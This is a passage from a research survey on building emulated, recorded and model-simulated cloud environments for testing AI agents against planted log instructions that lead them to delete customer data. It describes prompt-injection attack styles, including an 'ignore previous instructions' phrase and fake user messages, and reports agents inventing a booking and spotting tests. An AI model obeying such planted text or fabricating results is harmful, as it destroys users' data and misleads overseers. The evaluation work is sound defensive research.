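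Moto can still be used without an account, and several newer projects are advertised as replacements for LocalStack. Floci requires no token and claims to run real containers behind services such as EC2 and EKS. MiniStack claims to cover more than 56 services under a permissive open-source licence. The owner of one copy of MiniStack's code archived that copy in July 2026, so evaluators should check that the copy they choose is still maintained. AWSim's *IAM Policy Enforcement* describes a permission checker that follows AWS's rules, but the checker is also off by default. These are the projects' own descriptions, so a team should test its important calls on each emulator before choosing one.

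### The disk-space test without a disk

An emulator can hold most of what the disk-space test needs, including the volumes, the alarm, the log with the planted line, and the agent's permissions. If the evaluators save this state and reload it for each trial, the customer volume can keep the same identifier, so they can reuse a planted line that names it. They couldn't do this on AWS.

A volume that exists only as an entry in a record contains no files, so old logs can't fill it and the agent can't free space by deleting them. Evaluators can upload a metric showing the disk 95 percent full, but it will stay at 95 percent whatever the agent does, unless another program changes it. An agent that checks its work would conclude that its repair had failed, and might try something more drastic.

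One solution is to run the application in a real container with a small disk and use the emulator only for the AWS calls. A program would measure the container's disk and send the figure to the emulator. It would also have to apply changes made through the AWS API to the container. If the agent enlarges the volume, the container's disk has to grow, and if the agent deletes the customer volume, the application has to lose its records. The evaluators write this program themselves, so they have to test it as carefully as the emulator.

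The outcome check can read customer records in the container, as it would in a self-run cluster. It should also query the emulator to find out whether the customer volume still exists, and search the request log for deletion requests that the emulator rejected or didn't support.

The agent may notice that the account isn't real. In LocalStack's examples, the account number is twelve zeros, and new access keys start with letters that AWS doesn't use. A model trained on the documentation could recognise either. Evaluators should therefore change both where the emulator allows it, and search the transcripts for signs that the agent noticed.

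## Can fixed responses make the test repeatable?

An emulator computes each response from its stored records, so its developers need a rule for every operation an agent might try. When the agent has only a few tools, evaluators can instead write the responses by hand in a mock server, or record them from a real system and replay them. A second team with the same files can then give its agent exactly the same responses.

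### Canned replies and tools that keep state

The simplest mock keeps no state, so it returns the same text whatever the agent did before. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models in ten scenarios, such as online shopping and finance, with more than 400 tools. Unlike real interfaces, hand-made tools like these can't go down or change unexpectedly.

One of the benchmark's attacks adds an instruction to a tool's response, telling the agent to use an attack tool that the attacker has already added to the agent's toolkit. The attack succeeds if the agent uses that tool. Without state, evaluators can check little besides the agent's calls. The highest average attack success rate was 84.3 percent, but the models tested are now old, and the attacker in the disk-space test has a harder job because they can't add a tool and have to get the agent to misuse an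 ordinary one.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, published in the same year) uses programmed tools that share a state. If an agent changes something with one tool, another tool can show the change, and a program can inspect the result at the end. According to *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), AgentDojo has an average of 18.5 tools available per task, compared with 3 in Agent Security Bench, but covers four domains instead of ten. People wrote the environments for both benchmarks, and a tool that has to stay consistent with many others takes more work to write than one that returns a fixed text.

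### A mock office with a real Slack workspace

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea used mock servers to test whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks, including staff onboarding, refunds and moving software settings between code repositories. MCP servers provided all the tools. The mock servers offered some of a real server's tools and read from local data that the evaluators had written.

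This gave the evaluators control they would not have had with a live service. They could set timestamps to fit each scenario, and they disguised local file paths and domain names that might have shown the agent it was being tested. They also left irrelevant files and history in place, so the agent had to decide what to read. They ran real software for code hosting (GitLab) and blogging (Ghost) on their own machines.

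They made an exception for Slack, the workplace chat service, because they found it hard to reproduce an equivalent locally. The agent's messages went to a real workspace where users could see them. The live parts of a mixed setup like this need the same precautions as a live test. In one run, an agent that had never seen a booking confirmation added two flights to a real Google Calendar.

The task most like cloud operations was to move build settings from a private repository to a public one. The files contained deployment tokens, server addresses and other secrets. In the Korean institute's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but no model handled the data completely safely in more than 10 percent of its runs. A mock was enough to reveal this because the harm lay in what the agent copied, which the evaluators could see directly in its tool calls.

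The two institutes used the same scenarios, scoring criteria and three models, but each built its own test software and ran every scenario ten times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs that met every correctness criterion on the six scenarios Singapore designed.

| Model | Singapore's setup | Korea's setup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| C | 50.0 | 43.3 |

Model B came first in one setup and last in the other, though its safety scores were similar, with 100 percent of runs fully safe in Singapore's setup and 98.3 percent in Korea's. With 60 runs per cell, some of the variation is chance, but Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. The setups differed in their tool environments, their limits on run length, and how the agent talked to a simulated user. A team that wants others to reproduce its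 results therefore has to publish the whole harness as well as the data behind the tools.

Agents rarely said that they were in a simulation, and did so only in the flight-booking scenario. After a card error, one agent decided that the site was a demo and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it invented the reservation. Both agents had run into an obstacle first, which suggests that evaluators should pay particular attention to how a mock fails. An unconvincing error message could lead an agent to think nothing is at stake and act recklessly.

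A mock can also make an agent look safe by keeping it away from the risk. In one run, an agent read only the titles of some GitLab issues and never opened the text containing the secrets. The model that graded the run counted this as safe, but a human reviewer thought the criterion didn't apply. The institutes excluded such cases from the safety score and reported their frequency, which ranged from 0 to 19.1 percent of safety criteria across models and setups. The disk-space test also needs a "not applicable" category for agents that never read the planted line.

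### What ETOM leaves out

Fixed responses let evaluators include far more tools in a test than they could connect. *ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,375 tools from 491 MCP servers and needs no private key for any of them. It doesn't call the tools. For tasks with several steps, it uses a description of what each tool would return and scores the agent by comparing the tools it chose with the right ones.

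Dong and colleagues describe the result as fully reproducible, but they acknowledge that their simulation has no network delays, rate limits or messy text in the responses. They therefore present ETOM as a test of planning rather than of coping with noise. For a security test, the missing text is the biggest loss, because an attacker's instruction has to arrive in that kind of text. A description such as "returns a list of log entries" contains no actual entries in which an attacker could plant an instruction.

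Several tools often do the same job, so ETOM identifies 95 groups of interchangeable tools and accepts any member of a group as correct. Security evaluators who judge an attack by the agent's calls need a similar list of every call that could cause the harm. Otherwise, an agent that destroys the customer volume with a call they didn't anticipate will pass.

### Environments that a model writes before the test

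Mou and colleagues had a language model write stateful environments as ordinary programs, to avoid building them by hand. The model starts from existing examples of tool-use tasks and infers what kind of system each task belongs to, what information that system stores, which rules govern changes, and which operations it offers. It then writes the code. One model-driven agent tries out the tools while another checks the results against the rules, and the researchers discard environments that score too low.

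The attacks are also generated automatically. A program looks for text fields that one tool can write and another can read, such as a comment or the body of an email. It keeps only those that an agent reads while doing its normal task, and a model writes an instruction to insert in them. Other generated programs inspect the final state to check whether the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's task. The benchmark has 28 environments, 512 tools and 87 tasks, which average 15.6 steps each, compared with 4.2 in AgentDojo.

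Mou and colleagues report average costs of about $0.59 per environment, $0.03 per task and $0.05 per attack. At those prices, the 28 environments and 87 tasks, with six attacks on each task, would cost less than $50 in total, not counting discarded attempts.

Three master's students reviewed the benchmark and found that all 28 environments worked as their plans described. The students' judgments of whether a task had succeeded agreed with the checking programs more than 95 percent of the time. But a model had written the plans too. The learned cloud emulator in the previous section could be compared with AWS, whereas ToolHazard's hospital billing system does not correspond to any particular hospital's system, so the students could confirm that it was consistent but not that it was realistic. Mou and colleagues describe the benchmark as a repeatable stress test, not an estimate of the risk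 in production. None of its 28 environments is a cloud operations service.

Some of their results should still matter to anyone who writes a mock. Attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned a structured format such as JSON. They also worked better when the agent read the planted text early in the task, and when the text came near the end of a tool's response. A mock log tool that returns plain lines where the real one returns JSON could raise the attack success rate, even if every word of the log is accurate. Putting the planted line last could also raise it if the real tool would put that line in the middle.

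The benchmark also shows that a fixed attack becomes less useful for testing over time. One of its six attack styles, which earlier benchmarks also used, inserts text saying that the task is complete and that the model should ignore its previous instructions. It worked on GPT-5 in only 1.2 percent of cases. Another style, which poses as a message from the user and supplies the exact tool call to make, worked in 59.1 percent. A team that keeps rerunning the older attack will get repeatable results but will learn little about how its agent would handle current attackers.

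### Passing tests with the wrong behaviour

Research on ordinary software testing gives some idea of what can go wrong when evaluators ask a coding agent to write the mock server. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) took 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects and removed the mocks, which are the parts that imitate other components. They asked six language models and three coding agents to write the missing mocks, then measured whether the tests passed and whether the new mocks behaved like the reference ones.

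An agent could pass most of the tests with mocks that differed substantially from the reference ones. The agent mini-SWE-agent, running on a DeepSeek model, passed about 96 percent of the Python test cases, but its stubs, the parts of a mock that determine what a call returns, had an F1 score of only 49 out of 100 for agreement with the reference stubs. F1 falls when the agent leaves out a reference stub and when it adds one that doesn't match. The models and agents were better at choosing which component to imitate than at reproducing its behaviour. With more time, agents passed more tests, up to a point, but their mocks didn't become more faithful.

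The comparison may be too strict, because a stub can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. Ning and colleagues also studied mocks for testing small pieces of code, not tool servers for agents. But the same problem can arise in the disk-space test if a coding agent writes the mock server and the evaluators accept it as soon as another agent can clear the alert. This shows only that the mock runs. The evaluators also need to compare its responses with real ones, especially for the delete call.

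The study's results also varied when the inputs were fixed. The researchers ran each model three times with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. DeepSeek's pass rate on Java had a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points around an average of 44.1 percent. Evaluators who use fixed tool responses therefore still need to repeat their trials.

### Recording a real fault

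Evaluators can record responses from a real system instead of inventing them. The system has to work at least once, which rules out recording for many software tests, but a cloud evaluator can usually set one up. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 754 faults of 57 types on a Kubernetes cluster of four rented servers. It used two demonstration applications: an online shop with 11 services and a train ticket system with 41.

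For each recording, a language model first writes a plan for breaking the application in a particular way. A second agent restores the cluster to a clean state, confirms that everything works and carries out the plan. A third agent then checks that the intended defect is present and has caused the expected symptoms. This check is necessary because Kubernetes often repairs itself. If the plan is to make a server refuse new pods, for instance, Kubernetes may start them on another server, and the agent under test would have nothing to diagnose. The planning model can revise a failed plan up to three times. Of 800 candidate plans, the researchers rejected 46 because those plans never produced stable symptoms that an agent could diagnose.

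Once the fault is confirmed, a program runs 12 diagnostic tools on the broken system. The tools list and describe Kubernetes objects, fetch logs and alerts, test connections, show which services depend on each other, and display configuration and source code. The program runs each tool with its valid inputs, such as every service and server in the case, and stores every response. Cases average 599 responses for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket system. The files average 3.5 megabytes for the shop and 8.8 for the ticket system, small enough to share easily.

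During a test, the agent chooses its own tools and inputs. The replay program checks that each request is valid, then puts its inputs into a standard form so that equivalent requests get the same stored response from the real cluster. The agent can investigate in any order, and no cluster has to be running.

Agents can be compared more fairly with recorded responses because they all face the same incident. Wang and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 in a simple agent loop and in OpenAI's Codex software, which reached the recordings through MCP. On the shop's faults, the simple loop found the right cause in 81 percent of cases and Codex in 86 percent. The simple loop collected all the evidence needed to support the right cause in 68 percent of cases, and Codex did so in 83 percent. These gaps can't be due to one setup facing more severe faults, which could have happened if each had worked on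 its own live cluster.

The researchers could measure evidence with this precision because a recording is finite. They searched all the stored responses for each case and listed every one that revealed a relevant fact. Security evaluators could likewise list every response that contains a planted line, then check the transcript to see whether the agent received it and at which step.

The results also suggest how a planted diagnosis might succeed. The researchers examined 100 runs in which an agent had named the right cause without collecting complete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing log entry or event and never checked the configuration behind it. This worked because the logs were accurate, but a false entry would easily mislead an agent with the same habit.

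### Beyond the edge of the recording

The 12 tools are deliberately narrow. The one for recent logs accepts the name of a service and its namespace, the section of the cluster it belongs to, but no search words or time range. A program can therefore try every valid input in advance and record the results. CloudWatch lets an agent write its own searches, and no team could record the results of them all. For a tool like that, evaluators should store the raw log entries and run a real search program over them during the test, so the agent can search however it likes while the data stay the same.

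When a request falls outside a Cloud-OpsBench recording, the agent gets an error or an empty result, depending on the tool. The agent can't tell whether an empty result means that the cluster had nothing to show or that the recording lacks the answer. This can mislead it, because missing data is sometimes a real clue. If Kubernetes lists no running pods behind a service, for example, the service may be looking for the wrong label.

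Returning an error for an unrecorded request and keeping a list of such errors is safer. If the agent received one of these errors before it reached the planted line, the evaluators should mark the trial as inconclusive. If several agents make the same unrecorded request, the team needs to extend the recording, which it can do only if it kept the scripts that created the original system. Cloud-OpsBench kept its scripts so that cases could be recorded again when Kubernetes changes.

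Fixed responses also limit how much history an agent can see. Cloud-OpsBench keeps only the logs and events from between the last healthy check and the confirmation of the fault. It turns metrics into alerts, so an agent can learn that a value crossed a threshold but can't see how the value changed over time. A careful agent in the disk-space test might want to check how fast the disk filled over the past week, but it couldn't if the recording covered only one hour.

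Recorded timestamps go out of date, just as seeded ones do. The replay program can move every timestamp, including dates inside log messages, forward by the same amount. Alternatively, the evaluators can set the clock on the agent's machine to the time of the recording.

### What happens at the delete call

To record the disk-space test, evaluators set it up once on a real system, as they would for a live trial. They then store the alarm, the disk metric, the log entries and the list of volumes. The agent's investigation should replay well because the agent only reads data at that stage.

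Evaluators can also run a much better control trial with a recording than with a live service. They copy the recording and replace only the planted text, using harmless input that an ordinary user would send. Any consistent difference in the agent's behavior between the two versions must then come from that text. Trying another attack is almost as easy, although evaluators should first send the new text through the real application to see how the log stores it.

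Recorded responses fail when the agent changes something. Cloud-OpsBench has only read-only tools and excludes repairs. If the agent in the disk-space test tries to delete the customer volume, the replay program has no stored response and returns an error. If the agent then gives up, it looks safe, as it would if an emulator lacked the operation. If it looks for another way to delete the volume, it seems more determined than it would have if the first call had worked.

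If the test answers a delete request with a prepared success message, the recorded list of volumes still includes the one the agent deleted. A sensible agent checks the list afterwards, and may then delete the volume again or conclude that the system is broken. The disk reading never changes either, as with the uploaded metric in an emulator.

The easiest remedy is to log the attempt and end the trial. The evaluators can then count the attempts to delete the customer volume, and that count is often what they most want. As with a program that blocks the call, they don't learn what would have happened next. They also have to choose the stopping point carefully when an attack takes several steps. In the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues, an agent first added a software source and then installed an upgrade from it. If a trial ended at the first step, the evaluators wouldn't learn whether the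 agent would have taken the second.

Evaluators who need to see what happens after the agent changes something can add a small state model, a program that tracks the agent's changes and adjusts the recorded responses to match. Suppose a 100-gigabyte disk has 95 gigabytes in use, 60 of them taken up by old logs, and the alarm fires at 90 percent.

| The agent's call | Recording alone | Recording with a small state model |
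|---|---|---|
| List active alarms | Always shows the disk alarm | Drops the alarm when usage falls below 90 percent |
| Read disk usage | Always 95 percent | 35 percent after the agent removes the old logs |
| List volumes | Always shows both volumes | Leaves out a volume the agent has deleted |
| Remove old files | Error | Subtracts their size from the space in use |
| Delete the customer volume | Error | Refuses if the volume is attached or the agent lacks permission, otherwise marks it as deleted |

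The state model is a small emulator, so it can be wrong in the same ways as other emulators. The evaluators can reduce that risk at the end of the recording session, when they no longer need the real system. They can try to delete the attached volume and save the exact refusal, then detach the volume, delete it and save the response. They can also record the log again after the deletion, because an application that has lost its customer records will start to report errors, and an agent that checks the log should see them.

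They could instead record the whole system in every state the agent might create, but the number of states grows too quickly. Three independent changes, each either made or not made, give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Cloud-OpsBench's smaller application averages 599 responses per state, so ten changes would require more than 600,000 responses for a single case, even if the order of the changes made no difference.

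Leaks are easier to test with a recording than deletions are. If the planted line is an instruction to send out the contents of a configuration file, the recording can supply the file, and the evaluators need only add a tool that accepts the message and saves its contents. Later responses don't have to change unless the agent checks whether the message arrived.

### The same evidence or a system that responds

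SREGym and Cloud-OpsBench disagree about whether a frozen system is a fair test. Clark and colleagues built SREGym on a live cluster to test whether agents can resolve failures, because static datasets show only whether agents can detect and analyse them. An engineer can see the effect of a repair only on a running system. Clark and colleagues also regard an incident as a continuous loop in which earlier evidence and actions shape later decisions.

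Wang and colleagues object that two agents on live clusters may not be facing the same problem. The same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, depending on traffic, available memory and where Kubernetes places the pods. Repeating the runs improves the estimate of each agent's average performance, but it doesn't guarantee that two agents saw the same evidence. Every live run also needs a clean system, a warm-up period, a confirmed fault and a cleanup. Still, they accept that live variation is useful for testing whether an agent is robust.

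Cloud-OpsBench partly answers the objection to static data, because its agents have to decide what to look at. It doesn't answer the objection about repairs, and doesn't claim to. Recordings are better for comparing how easily the same planted diagnosis misleads two agents, or for testing whether a new prompt makes an agent more suspicious. Evaluators are better off with a live cluster if they want to find out whether a misled agent goes on to destroy anything, and whether it notices and stops.

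Repeatability can also make results seem more precise than they are. As with the repeated texts in LogJack, replaying one recording 1,000 times provides little evidence of how an agent would respond to a different log. For a fixed number of trials, recording more incidents and repeating each one less often is usually better.

A team can also use recordings to choose which cases to test live. Suppose 1,500 trials with recorded responses cover 100 cases, and agents try to delete the customer volume in 9 of those cases. The team can rebuild those 9 on a live cluster to see how much damage follows. It should add a few cases chosen at random from the other 91, because an agent that got stuck on a request with no recorded response may never have reached the delete call.

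## Can a language model play the cloud service?

A language model can write some response to almost any call an agent makes, whereas recorded responses cover only the calls someone recorded, and a state model covers only the changes its authors thought of. Evaluators describe the tools to the language model, and it writes each response during the test, so they need no cloud account, no cluster and hardly any code. The drawback is that the volumes, logs and permissions exist only in text the language model has read or written.

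### What goes into a simulated response

Researchers usually call the model that writes the responses a simulator. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave their simulator the tools' descriptions, the expected response format, a sample of an earlier interaction and the history of the current one. In one example, an agent looked up a customer's profile, which the simulator had never seen. The simulator took what it could from booking details earlier in the conversation and made up the rest, including a date of birth and the address "123 Main St".

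Evaluators can also give the simulator hidden state, meaning facts the agent has to discover. In the disk-space test, these would include the two volumes, what each holds, how full the disk is and what the agent's credentials allow. The table shows two sets of responses a simulator might write to the same six calls.

| The agent's call | Consistent responses | Contradictory responses |
|---|---|---|
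| List volumes | The server's disk and the customer volume | The server's disk and the customer volume |
| Detach the customer volume | Detached | Detached |
| Delete the customer volume | Deleted | Deleted |
| List volumes | Only the server's disk | The server's disk and the customer volume |
| Search the application's log | Errors about missing customer records | Successful customer lookups |
| Read disk usage | 95 percent | 60 percent |

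Each response in the right-hand column looks reasonable by itself, but together they are impossible. The deleted volume is still listed, the application still finds its records, and deleting a separate volume has freed space on the full disk. The last error is the worst for a security test because an agent that checked its work would conclude that the false advice the attacker planted was right.

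The outcome is also harder to verify when a language model plays the service. On a live service or an emulator, a program can check whether the volume still exists. With a language model, the evaluators have only the transcript, and the result depends on whether they believe the third response or the fourth.

### ToolEmu and its unlucky sandbox

Ruan and colleagues brought this method into agent safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolEmu as a set of 144 test cases using 36 sets of tools, including ones for bank accounts, health records, smart locks and traffic control. A language model simulates all the tools, so nobody had to build a mock banking system or connect to a real one.

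ToolEmu has no outside attacker. The user makes a harmless request that leaves out something the agent needs to know, and the test is whether the agent guesses. This setup resembles the disk-space test with the planted line removed.

A careless agent can pass an ordinary simulation by luck, because a wrong guess may do no damage. ToolEmu's adversarial variant makes this less likely. The simulator also receives a description of what the request leaves out and which risky actions might follow, and it uses this to set up a situation in which the agent is more likely to fail. For the full disk, it might add a large volume with a name like "data-old" that actually holds the customer records. After the run, one evaluator model scores the transcript for safety from 0 to 3, and another scores how well the agent helped the user.

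Bonagiri and colleagues used the adversarial variant to test 12 models with and without instructions to quit when they couldn't rule out harm. The instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72 percent of its tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness barely changed.

They conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The simulator may also have contributed to this result, since it was designed to create trouble in every case, which makes quitting seem to sacrifice less than it would in ordinary work. Scores from an adversarial simulator are useful for comparing two prompts, but they don't estimate how often an agent causes harm. The grading adds some uncertainty too, because Qwen3-32B scored every run, including its own.

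*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) raises the more basic objection that ToolEmu's developers checked its responses only for plausibility, never against those of a real service. A plausible response is enough to test whether an agent asks before transferring money, but not to determine whether a deletion would have succeeded.

### Convincing people is the easy part

Plausible responses can fool people. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) aimed to fix ToolBench, an older benchmark whose online tools had decayed until only 44.4 percent of calls still worked. Its server first looks for a stored response. If there is none, it tries the real tool, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the tool's documentation and up to five real examples. The server saves every new response for reuse.

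The researchers showed three reviewers real and simulated responses for 70 tools and asked which looked more real. The reviewers often couldn't tell, and when they chose, they favoured the simulated responses.

A year later, the same group measured fidelity more directly, with much less favorable results. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a grading model scored how well simulators followed a tool's documentation and the request, and it could compare their text with the real response. GPT-4o scored 5.9 out of 10 on successful calls but only 2.1 on failed ones. The researchers then trained a small open model on about 95,000 requests and responses from more than 7,000 tools, and it scored 8.3 on failed calls to tools that weren't in its training data. Agents solved noticeably fewer tasks when GPT-4o simulated the tools than when they used the real ones, while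 results with the trained simulator were close to the real results.

Failed calls matter most to a security test because they include the provider's refusals. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do better when they can read the tool's code. But a simulator can learn to imitate failures without learning much about refusals. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator of more than 20,000 tools on four kinds of failed call: an input of the wrong type, a missing input, an input that doesn't exist and an invalid value. All four are mistakes in the call, whereas AWS can refuse a correct call because of the state of the account, as when it refuses to delete a volume that is attached.

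Simulators like this one exist mainly to train agents, which requires less accuracy than testing them. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, argue that reasonable and consistent responses are enough for training. An agent learning to use a weather tool has to pass the right city and date and read the answer correctly, so it hardly matters whether the reported weather is accurate. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for testing.

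### A payment of $100.01

Zhang tested accuracy by running the same calls on real services and on a simulator. Many applications consist of small services that call one another, so developers testing one service need stand-ins for the others. MIRAGE sends each request and the conversation so far to a language model, usually Claude Sonnet, which returns a status code and the content of the response.

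The study covers 110 scenarios and 14 pairs of services, each made up of a caller and the service it depends on. They come from two public demonstration shops and an unpublished system that no model could have memorised. A scenario passes the structural test if all the status codes match and the responses have the same fields and value types. It passes the value-level test if the values the caller reads also match, apart from details such as timestamps that would differ between two real runs. A program judges the clear cases. Two other models judge the rest, and a person decides when they disagree.

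| Method | Structure matches (%) | Values match too (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the closest recording | 11 | 0 |
| Apply rules extracted from recordings | 13 | 1 |
| Adapt real recorded response content | 37 | 7 |
| MIRAGE without the service's source code | 33 | 18 |
| MIRAGE with the source code | 99 | 93 |

One of the shops has a payment service that declines charges above $100. When a test tried to charge $100.01, the first two recording methods approved the payment because their recordings included no declined charges. MIRAGE read the limit in the source code and declined the charge. Recordings could miss AWS's rule against deleting attached volumes in the same way if they include only successful deletions.

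The comparison puts recordings at a greater disadvantage than the table shows. For the two shops, the recordings contained each request's address and status but not the content of the response, as is common in production tracing. The first two methods therefore had no content to replay and returned a placeholder, which was bound to fail. Zhang gave the third method real content from successful requests, and it still reached only 7 percent. But the scenarios were deliberately chosen to focus on errors and unusual cases missing from the recordings. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a set of recordings like Cloud-OpsBench would perform, since it stores the full response to every valid input its tools accept.

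### AWS keeps its source code to itself

A simulator of a commercial cloud service will usually have to work without the source code, so its accuracy will probably be closer to the 18 percent MIRAGE averaged without source code than to the 93 percent it averaged with it. Results without source code varied widely between services. MIRAGE matched every scenario for one shop's cart, whose behaviour was evident from how other services used it. It matched only 9 percent for the other shop's user accounts, because the answers depended on accounts stored inside the service. Cloud permissions are more like the user accounts, since a simulator can't determine whether an agent is allowed to delete a volume without a record of the agent's permissions.

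AWS may still be easier to simulate than one would expect from the 18 percent figure. Zhang's simulator had only the caller's code and a summary of past traffic, whereas a model simulating AWS could use the thousands of pages of documentation that AWS publishes. Bhatnagar and colleagues had a model write an emulator from such documentation, and it came close to AWS in a small test, though the emulator was an ordinary program rather than a model answering each call.

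Giving the simulator example responses helped much more than using a stronger model. Zhang had Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 retry the 90 scenarios that Sonnet had failed without source code, and together they fixed 11. When Sonnet received one example response for each type of request, with the changing values removed, its structural score rose from 33 to 77 percent and its value-level score rose from 18 to 40 percent.

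A team could collect such examples from AWS in one short session with a disposable account. The examples should include refusals as well as successes. Even so, 40 percent is too low to trust the simulator with the delete call.

Each simulated response took about 1.5 seconds with Sonnet and 3 with Opus. Running all the scenarios cost $0.16 to $0.82 per simulated service, or about 1 to 6 cents per response. If each of the 1,500 trials in the earlier example needed 30 responses, the simulator would add 19 to 38 hours, far less than the 1,000 hours of the live test. It would also add roughly $540 to $2,800 in cost, and probably more, because long agent histories contain more text to process than Zhang's scenarios, which averaged 1.7 calls.

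### The right answer and the wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulators keep track of changes to an environment's state. For each of 400 tool calls in 167 invented environments, the model was given the tool's code and the exact state before the call, and had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers, so no model was involved in the grading.

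The seven models tested include Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the lowest and highest scores from an expanded set with 100 calls in each row.

| Changes caused by the call | Response exactly right (%) | State exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69 | 98–100 |
| 1 | 27–95 | 53–81 |
| 2 | 33–93 | 22–39 |
| 5 | 27–87 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 11–89 | 6–24 |

In the original 400 calls, the models got the state right at most 4 percent of the time when five things changed. They did slightly better when seven things changed, seemingly because some of those calls make changes that all follow the same pattern, such as blocking out a week of dates in a calendar. Reasoning before answering helped only a little. On calls that changed something, the models got the state right 19 to 25 percent of the time with reasoning and 10 to 23 percent without it.

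These scores are strict because a single wrong timestamp counts as a failure. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value no model could have predicted because it existed only once the code ran, such as the current time. Such an error wouldn't matter in the disk-space test, but others would. The models often left out a new record that a call should have created, and when there were five or more changes, many models listed none. An evaluator who relied on a simulated log of API calls might find no trace of a deletion the agent had made.

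The error won't always be visible in the transcript. At five changes, four of the seven models gave exactly the right response in 73 to 90 percent of the cases where they got the state wrong. The agent would read a correct confirmation and carry on, and the mistake would show up only if a later call depended on it.

Liu and colleagues scored the whole state, while Zhang scored what the caller could see, usually after one or two calls. This difference could explain why MIRAGE matched all 18 of its scenarios about sequences of changes when it had the source code. A simulator can do well on short sequences and still lose track of the state later. MIRAGE also keeps only the last 20 requests and responses. Agents in SREGym ran an average of about 20 or more read-only commands before their first change, so by the time an agent deleted a volume, the first list of volumes might already have dropped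 out of the simulator's input.

### Refusals that nobody programmed

Simulators also reject calls that the real code would accept. In one EnvSimBench case, the real code accepted a call that added three wildlife sightings, but four models rejected the sightings for reasons that appear nowhere in the code. Three of the models said that valid latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. In another case, DeepSeek's model refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state given to the models showed it as in progress.

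These models probably relied on what such systems usually do. Real task managers often refuse to complete a task twice. Cloud services have many familiar safeguards too, so a simulator might require confirmation before a deletion or report a recovery period that the provider doesn't offer. In a simulation of the PocketOS incident, the simulator might have given the API deletion the recovery period that Railway then offered only in its dashboard. The deletion would then have been a minor inconvenience instead of a disaster, and the response would have looked normal.

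The opposite error, allowing a deletion that AWS would refuse, inflates the attack success rate, just as it does with an emulator. Evaluators can detect both errors before the test by sending the simulator a fixed list of calls with known answers, including several that should fail. This check doesn't require an agent, so they can easily repeat it whenever they change the simulator's instructions.

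### When the simulator reads the planted line

A planted instruction is meant for the agent, but the simulator also reads it if it appears in the history or the hidden state. Since the simulator is also a language model, it might follow the instruction. It could report the customer volume as deleted when the agent had only searched the log. It could also treat the attacker's diagnosis as fact and lower the disk usage after the deletion, as in the contradictory example above.

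MIRAGE and EnvSimBench didn't include attackers, so they don't show how often this happens. Shah's LogJack results are a reason to take it seriously, because some models issued commands that had been planted in the logs they read. Playing a cloud service is a different task from repairing one, though, so the rates could be much higher or lower.

A simulator may also change the attack. If evaluators ask it for a log that contains a malicious line, it may make the line vaguer, add a warning or leave it out. The agent then faces a weaker attack than the one the evaluators designed, and the attack varies between trials.

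A simple program can prevent most of this. The simulator receives only a neutral marker in place of the planted line, and the program replaces the marker with the exact text just before the agent receives the response. The agent may still repeat that text in a later call, so the program also has to filter the agent's calls before they reach the simulator.

Evaluators can check whether the planted line influences the simulator by sending the same sequence of calls with the line and with harmless text in its place. They should run each version several times, since responses vary anyway. If the disk usage or the list of volumes differs consistently between the two versions, the attack has influenced the simulator.

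### Hints in the hidden state

A simulator that is told the purpose of a test can reveal it to the agent. ToolEmu's adversarial variant has to be told which mistake the agent might make, so it could name a volume "critical-customer-data" or add a warning to its response. The agent might then appear careful only because of the hint. The simulator could also make the attack too easy by returning the planted line in response to every search.

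Zhang tested a related problem by telling the simulator in advance which calls would come, but not the right answers. This made no material difference to its accuracy scores. For one service, the simulator matched all 19 scenarios without this information and 18 with it. Zhang didn't check whether the information led the simulator to give hints to an agent.

Evaluators who want unlucky situations like ToolEmu's can use one model to invent them and another to answer the agent's calls. The first model is given the risk and writes the situation before the test, and people review it. The second is given only ordinary facts about the system, such as each volume's name, size and contents. Its prompt doesn't need to mention that the agent is being tested or what would count as a failure.

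Invented details can also reveal that the system isn't real. The profile in Li and colleagues' example had the address "123 Main St" and an email address at example.com, a domain reserved for examples. A capable agent could recognise either as invented. Evaluators can give the simulator a list of realistic names, addresses and identifiers to use instead of stock ones.

### Let a program keep the volumes

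Giving the simulator an explicit state removes one source of contradictions, because the model no longer has to reconstruct the state from the conversation. But in EnvSimBench, models that were given an explicit state still updated it badly and were reliable only when nothing needed to change.

It is therefore safer to let a program keep the state and make the changes, as the small state model does for recorded responses. The language model then answers only the calls that read something, for example by writing ordinary log entries or describing a server, and the program gives it the current state each time. The outcome check can then query the program instead of relying on the transcript.

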